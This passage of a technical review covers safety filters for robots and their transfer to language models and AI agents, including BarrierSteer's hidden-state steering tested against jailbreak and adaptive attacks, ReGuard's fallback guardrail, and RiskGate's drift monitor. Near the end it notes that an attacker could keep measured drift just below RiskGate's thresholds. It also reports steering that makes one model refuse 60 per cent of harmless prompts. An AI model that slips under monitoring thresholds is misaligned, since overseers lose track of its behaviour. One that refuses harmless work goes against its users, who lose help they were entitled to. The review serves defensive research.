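Safety filters can also stop a robot permanently, as the undesired equilibria behind an obstacle showed. Predictive filters look further ahead, but they can also stall if they follow only one route. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) simulated a car that could park in any of four places. A learned policy proposed a route to each place and gave each route a weight. When a wall blocked the preferred side and the filter followed only the most likely route, the car had no collisions in 50 runs but never reached a parking place.

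Their own filter considers all four routes at once. It treats them as a mixture of normal distributions over trajectories x, with density

P(x) = α₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + α₄N(x; μ₄, Σ₄),

where α is a route's weight, μ its average path and Σ the spread around that path. The filter looks for the trajectory with the highest density among those that satisfy the constraints. If the preferred route is blocked, a trajectory near another route scores higher than stopping at the wall. The car parked in 48 of 50 runs with a one-second horizon and in all 50 with a two-second horizon, again without collisions. The filter has no terminal safe set, so it does not guarantee recursive feasibility.

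Jun and Joa also prove a bound on how much filtering can reduce the reward. The bound grows with the square root of the KL divergence between the filtered policy and the original one. If the filter always outputs one definite input and the original policy spreads its probability over a continuous range, this divergence is infinite, so the bound does not limit the loss.

### Pushing a policy away from what it has learned

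A policy trained on demonstrations is reliable mainly in situations that resemble them. A filter that pushes the robot off its path can put it in a situation no demonstration covered, and the policy may then fail at its task.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured this effect with a real robot arm that sorted blocks while a person reached for other blocks on the same table. With a CBF filter, the arm completed the task in 43 per cent of runs. The filter often moved the arm aside to positions that were not in the training data, and the policy had difficulty recovering. Without any filter, the arm finished in 77 per cent of runs but broke the safety rules in every one. The filter reduced success more in simulation, where the average across three tasks was 4 per cent with it and 70 per cent without it.

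Filters do not always have this drawback. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) checks each learned plan by computing all the space the robot could sweep through, and switches to a verified stopping plan if the check fails. In a maze, a learned policy always reached the goal, but only 15 per cent of its runs were free of violations. With the filter, 97 per cent of runs reached the goal safely.

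Across 32 trained policies for a robot arm picking up a can, the filter changed the share of safe successes by between −18 and +16 percentage points. Some policies had learned to push clutter out of the way, which the filter no longer allowed. For one type of policy, the average run took nearly twice as long because the filter kept rejecting its plans.

### Braking along the intended path

Römer and colleagues avoid the problem with path-consistent filtering, which changes the robot's speed but not its path. Their method joins the policy's sequence of actions into a smooth trajectory that the arm can follow. At each control step, the filter checks a short piece of this trajectory followed by a braking manoeuvre along the same path. The robot continues if the check succeeds and otherwise carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed. The policy receives camera images and joint angles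 but not velocities, so slowing the arm does not produce unfamiliar inputs.

The guarantee depends on the braking manoeuvre, as it did on the backup controllers described earlier. The filter compares all the space the arm could occupy with all the space the person could reach. The proof therefore requires known limits on the person's speed and acceleration, the sensor errors and how far the arm strays from its trajectory. In some tasks the robot may touch the person, provided its kinetic energy is low enough. For a fork approaching a person's mouth, the energy limit was 0.001 joules, based on the risk to the eye.

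With this filter, the arm sorted the blocks in 80 per cent of runs. Across four combinations of task and policy, the average success rate was 80 per cent with the filter and 79 per cent without it, and the filtered robot never broke the safety rules. Each check took about 0.2 milliseconds.

Path-consistent braking works when the obstacle eventually moves away. If a box lies across the path, the robot stops in front of it and waits forever unless the policy proposes another route. Römer and colleagues leave such stationary obstacles to future work.

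### Using both layers

*PC-Diffuser*, a planner for self-driving cars by Ku and Lyu (2026), combines path-consistent filtering with correction during generation. At each sampling step, it predicts the finished trajectory and simulates a car following it. A CBF filter reduces the car's speed where necessary but leaves its steering unchanged. The planner then adds noise to the corrected trajectory and continues sampling from there.

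The tests used 68 simulated traffic scenes in which the original planner always crashed. PC-Diffuser crashed in 10 per cent of them, compared with 79 to 89 per cent for three versions of SafeDiffuser. It crashed in 17 per cent when the filter was applied only once, at the end, and in 21 per cent without the tracking controller that makes the motion feasible. Filtering at every step took five times as long as the original planner, so the car could make only two plans a second. Filtering only at the end took 1.5 times as long.

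Any safety guarantee comes from the last correction, since the earlier ones only help the model find a trajectory that needs less correction. The proof shows that the car can always satisfy the barrier condition by choosing a speed of zero, but it assumes that the car can stop instantly and that the other cars stand still. This is the passive safety that Kim warns about. Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining crashes to simulated cars that sometimes close in from all sides. They also point out that emergency braking, a common fallback, can be dangerous in dense traffic.

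A plan alone can guarantee safety if its safety margin is larger than the robot's greatest deviation from it. On the Budapest track, a plan that stayed more than 17 centimetres from the obstacle would have been enough, provided the car never strayed more than 17 centimetres from the plan. *SAD-Flower* (2025) tries to reduce the deviation by also enforcing the input limits and the dynamics while generating the plan. This helps only to the extent that its learned model of the dynamics is accurate.

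More often, the guarantee comes from the layer closest to the motors. In the Simplex architecture, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes, a high-performance controller drives until safety is at risk, then a simpler verified controller takes over. The planner can be slow and unverified, while a faster layer checks each of its commands. According to *Physical AI* (2026), this layer needs up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

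The planner and the filter also need to fail independently. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can repeat the planner's mistake if both rely on the same faulty camera or map. If an obstacle is missing from the map, the planner may draw a path straight through it, and the filter will let the robot follow it.

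## Do the guarantees carry over to language models and AI agents?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, every layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which summarises the text so far. Several groups have recently treated this process as a controlled system and applied barrier functions or viability theory to it.

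Some of them change the hidden states while the model writes, so that the text stays harmless. Others leave the model alone and replace the actions of an agent, a language model that acts on the world by clicking on a website or steering a vehicle, for example. The terms of control theory mean different things in the two cases:

| | Steering text | Filtering an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| State | the model's hidden state | the world, which the agent knows only through text or sensors |
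| Input | a change to the hidden state | the agent's next action |
| Dynamics | how the hidden state changes between tokens or between layers | how the world responds to the action |
| Failure set | hidden states that lead to harmful text | outcomes such as a collision or an overspent budget |

An engineer can write down all four for the cart, but usually has to learn or assume the dynamics and the failure set for a language model.

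### Classifiers as barrier functions

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) learn the barrier function from examples. Their method, BarrierSteer, starts with 320 harmful requests and uses nine attack methods to disguise them so that a model is more likely to comply. An existing classifier labels each of the model's answers as safe or unsafe, and every hidden state from an answer gets that answer's label. This gives about 2.75 million labelled hidden states per model. They then train four small neural networks so that all four outputs are non-negative on every safe state and at least one is negative on each unsafe state.

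Let x be the hidden state and b a barrier. BarrierSteer assumes the dynamics ẋ = u, and treats the model's own step from one token to the next, xₜ − xₜ₋₁, as the proposed input. If b(xₜ) is negative, it solves

minimise ‖u − (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)‖²  subject to  ∇b(xₜ) · u + αb(xₜ) ≥ 0

and replaces xₜ with xₜ₋₁ + u. Here α is a positive constant. A smoothed minimum combines the four barriers into one, so a formula gives the solution.

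Suppose the hidden state is a single number and b(x) = x. If the model moves the state from 1 to −0.5, the proposed input is −1.5. With α = 0.1, the constraint requires u ≥ 0.05, so the filter changes the input to 0.05 and the state becomes 1.05. But if the state starts at −1 and the model leaves it there, the constraint requires only u ≥ 0.1, and the corrected state is −0.9, which is still unsafe.

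The theorem assumes that the barriers are smooth and that the hidden state follows ẋ = u over one step. It also needs the gradient of the combined barrier to be non-zero at unsafe states, although this is not among its stated assumptions. Under these conditions the corrected step satisfies the CBF inequality, so a state inside the learned safe set stays there. If the state is outside the set, the violation shrinks by a factor of at least e^α per step, which is about 10 per cent for α = 0.1.

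BarrierSteer sets the drift to zero, so its assumed dynamics are those of Kim's velocity-controlled robot, for which almost any function is a CBF. These dynamics describe the correction but leave out the language model, which then chooses a token that affects the next hidden state. Unlike an ordinary CBF filter, BarrierSteer also acts only once b is negative. The theorem therefore covers a single correction, not a whole answer.

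### How well does the steering work?

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on four open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, using 80 harmful requests that were not in the training data and the same nine attack methods. SaP, an earlier method, uses flat boundaries and searches for each correction by gradient descent. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns compare the model without steering and with BarrierSteer:

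| Model | Successful attacks, no steering | SaP | BarrierSteer | Harmless prompts refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 28 → 32 | 74 → 74 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 20 → 21 | 64 → 63 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 42 → 43 | 21 → 21 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 28 → 29 | 25 → 13 |

These are large improvements, with little loss of capability except in Qwen2, whose maths score halved. The score fell about as far with SaP and two other steering methods. BarrierSteer took 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token on Qwen2, compared with 191 for SaP.

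BarrierSteer's improvement depends both on detecting unsafe states and on the direction and size of the correction, which it computes from the barrier's gradient. On Gemma, Tran and colleagues used the learned barrier to decide when to intervene but then applied a fixed correction. With two versions of this method, 12.5 and 18.2 per cent of attacks still succeeded.

In another experiment, they trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm. Qwen2 gave harmful answers to 22.8 per cent of the test prompts without steering, 4.7 per cent on average with a single barrier, and 0.9 per cent with all 14 combined. But the theorem guarantees little here, because the smoothing was extremely strong. It used τ = 100 in the earlier notation, so where all 14 barriers are equal, the combined barrier is lower than their minimum by 100 × ln 14 ≈ 264. The combined barrier can be non-negative only if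 at least one of the 14 reaches 264. The set that the theorem protects may well be empty, even though the steering worked.

### Keeping a fixed distance from the boundary

A control barrier function (CBF) allows the state to come arbitrarily close to the boundary of the safe set, where a small classifier error could let unsafe text through. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a filter that keeps the state a minimum distance from that boundary.

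The analysis uses an idealised continuous-time model of the network, in which time stands for depth, so tokens move as they pass through the layers. A classifier gives the last token a toxicity score, which must stay below a threshold. Let h be the threshold minus the score. The controller changes the first token, which influences the last one through attention. This control input first appears in the second derivative of h, as the input does for the cart's position.

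The filter uses a barrier Lyapunov function,

V(h) = ln(h / (h − ε)),

which grows without limit as h falls towards the minimum distance ε. The designer also chooses a larger target distance, h_c, and the filter enforces

V̇ ≤ −β(V(h) − V(h_c)),

where β is a positive constant. With their values of ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and β = 2, this means that at h = 0.2 the distance must grow at a rate of at least 0.12. At h = 0.5 it may shrink at a rate of up to 0.73. The filter therefore pushes the state back towards the target distance whenever it gets closer than that.

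Singh and colleagues prove that h never falls below the smaller of its starting value and h_c, on these conditions:

1. The toxicity score is twice continuously differentiable. Many classifiers are not, but a designer can use a smooth approximation. If the approximation is never wrong by more than η, the guaranteed distance shrinks by η.
2. Changing the first token can move the last token in any direction, and the gradient of the score is not zero.
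3. The controller acts continuously and its input has no limit.
4. At the start, h is above ε and already satisfies the required rate.

The guarantee lasts only while the state stays in a region where the second condition holds. This region cannot contain every safe state, because the gradient is zero where the score is lowest. The correction can become arbitrarily large near those states. The idealised model also leaves out separate layers, rounding and the random choice of tokens.

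The experiment used a transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. In 150 runs, the median closest approach to the boundary was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with a CBF. No run crossed the boundary, but 1.3 per cent of the runs with the new filter came closer than ε. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simulation's time steps caused this, since the theorem requires continuous control. When they added worst-case disturbances of size 0.1 to the input, the state crossed the boundary in 18 per cent of runs with the new filter and 55 per cent with the CBF.

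The new filter used about 56 times as much control effort. The comparison also favors the new filter because the experiment did not include an ordinary CBF with h − ε in place of h, which could keep the same minimum distance. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models.

### When refusing to act causes harm

Existing guardrails for AI agents, which check a model's inputs or outputs, mostly respond to danger by blocking the output. But if an agent is driving a car towards an obstacle at high speed, refusing to steer can cause a crash. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that a guardrail needs a fallback policy that replaces the dangerous action with a safe one.

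Their failure set consists of outcomes in the world rather than forbidden text. For a shopping agent, the margin l is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The agent does not know the true state s of the world, so the guardrail uses an internal representation z, which encodes recent observations and actions. The safety value function is again the best achievable minimum of l over all future time, but it now depends on z. The states z where it is non-negative form the latent safe set.

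This definition assumes that z determines the state of the world. If a text description leaves out an obstacle, a safe road and a blocked one can produce the same z, and any function of z will give both the same value. Pandya and colleagues note that a robust version would have to treat z as safe only if every state consistent with it is safe.

They approximate the value function by reinforcement learning. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, which they train to estimate

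Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)l(s′) + γ min{ l(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) },

where a is the proposed action, and s′ and z′ are the next state and its representation. If Q is positive, ReGuard allows the action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q.

The discount factor γ, here 0.99, makes the training converge but gives distant failures less weight. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure and −1 from then on. If the failure is at least 70 steps away, Q is positive and ReGuard would allow the action, even with perfect training.

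### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving experiment, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two round obstacles on a narrow road. At each step, the controller read a text description and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. Each controller drove the car on its own:

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training method, with access to the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
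| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025 and were not trained for this task, so the comparison provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. ReGuard performed nearly as well as the controller that knew the exact state. But its monitor was too permissive, rejecting only 56 per cent of the actions after which ReGuard's own fallback policy failed to prevent a failure.

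Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect other language models driving a simulated car, and compared it with LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail they retrained for the task. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action. It did not help the car reach its goal more often. Adding a good recovery policy made little difference, because LlamaGuard had learned to recognise only actions that fail at the next step. By the time it flagged an action, it was often too late to recover, as it was for the robot in Kim's experiment that looked two steps ahead.

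The shopping agent could remove up to five items before checkout and had to keep the cart under 50 dollars. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the model it was built on succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training. Eight carts are too few to conclude much from the difference between five and seven successes.

In the third experiment, the language model advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. ReGuard intervened only when the driver's intended action looked unsafe. This raised the share of safe arrivals from 45 to 64 per cent for an ordinary driver, and from 26 to 42 per cent for one that listened only to urgent advice. ReGuard intervened at 62 and 72 per cent of steps, respectively. However, the prompt already included the safe steering action, so the experiment tested only whether ReGuard could persuade the driver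 to take it.

These results are all empirical. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, but they suggest that statistical tests like those used for learned value functions could provide one after training.

### Estimating the time until an agent becomes unsafe

An agent's behaviour can also drift over hundreds of actions, even if no single action breaks a rule. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, apply viability theory to this problem. In their system, RiskGate, the state consists of three statistics: how far the agent's recent behaviour has moved from a reference, how unequally the system blocks requests from different groups, and how unstable the system's learned thresholds are. The viable region contains the states in which all three are within their limits.

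RiskGate measures the remaining distance to each limit as a fraction of that limit and combines the three fractions in a weighted average called the viability index. It fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index. If the line falls at rate r, the estimated time until the agent leaves the viable region is the current index divided by r.

Marín and Chaudhary work through an example in which an agent assesses loan applications and slowly begins to treat a minority group differently. After 300 applications, the three distances are 0.96, 0.38 and 0.83, and the index is 0.76. The index falls by 0.000624 per application, so the estimate is about 1,219 more applications before it reaches zero. But the second distance, the only one shrinking much, reaches zero after only 181 more, and the index doesn't reflect this because the other two distances keep it high.

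They call this estimate conservative, but it overstates the time left, so a warning based on it could come too late. They acknowledge that it works badly when only one limit is at risk of being crossed, and suggest a separate estimate for each limit. In the example, a separate check on the difference between groups triggers the intervention.

Marín and Chaudhary prove a much weaker result, which they call "deliberately weak". At any moment, RiskGate may keep its thresholds, tighten them or stop the agent. From every viable or stopped state, some choice keeps the system in a viable or stopped state for ever, because stopping is always allowed. The cart would satisfy the same theorem if a switch could lift it off the track. Keeping the agent viable without stopping it would require tightening to work faster than the behaviour drifts, which they assume but do not prove. Stopping can also be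 harmful, as in the example of the car heading for an obstacle.

They report no experiments, and the numbers in their example come from assumed rates. In a second example, the index fails entirely to detect the danger. An attacker attempts five transfers of 4,800 dollars to the same account, each just below the 5,000-dollar limit for extra approval. The index stays near 0.91 throughout, and a separate rule about sequences of transfers blocks the fifth.

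### Do the assumptions hold?

For a round obstacle, we can use geometry to write a barrier function that is negative throughout the failure set. For harmful text, we have no formula to check the learned barrier against. A verifier could prove facts about the barrier's neural network, but not that the network's output is negative for every hidden state that leads to harmful text.

Tran and colleagues accept this and say that BarrierSteer has no worst-case guarantee, because their data are finite, the number of possible texts is enormous, and later layers can turn a hidden state that looks safe into unsafe text. But they argue that learned classifiers of this kind are already useful for detecting unsafe text in deployed systems, and that developers can add barriers for new kinds of harm. The classifier that labelled the training answers also judged the answers in their attack tests, so the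 results would not reveal harmful text that it consistently misses.

The dynamics are no easier to establish. The two text filters rely on simplified equations, and ReGuard learns from a simulator. A simulator is easy to build for a car with three state variables, but Pandya and colleagues say that building reliable ones for many agents remains an open problem. For example, a simulator for an agent that negotiates with people would have to predict their responses.

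Someone also has to define failure. Distance to an obstacle and money left in a budget are simple numbers, but there is no obvious equivalent for misleading advice or a breach of privacy. Pandya and colleagues suggest written rules, formal logic or another AI model as a judge. In their driving experiment, the results depended heavily on the judge. They trained two controllers the same way, except that one learned from correct labels and the other from a language model's judgements. The first reached the goal safely in 82 per cent of runs and the second in 44 per cent.

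Adversaries make all these problems worse. Robust control assumes a known limit on disturbances, but an attacker can search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Singh and colleagues prove that their filter tolerates disturbances to its input up to a certain size. But a malicious prompt changes the starting state, and the theorem does not cover prompts that violate the starting condition. Marín and Chaudhary say that an attacker who understands RiskGate's thresholds could keep the measured drift just below them, and they leave formal bounds on such attacks as an open problem.

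Tran and colleagues measured the effect with an adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the model while BarrierSteer is running. The table gives the percentage of these attacks that succeeded for two values of α:

| Model | No steering | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70 | 73 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 74 | 61 | 20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 72 | 19 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 62 | 25 | 13 |

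Gemma resisted all nine standard attacks at both settings, but more than half of the adaptive attacks on it succeeded. Tran and colleagues warn that a near-zero success rate on the standard attacks does not mean complete protection.

They say their main results use α = 0.01, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match their separate results for α = 0.1. Only the Qwen2 figures match those for α = 0.01. The choice matters because at α = 0.1, Qwen2 resisted more of the adaptive attacks but refused 60 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 29 per cent at α = 0.01.
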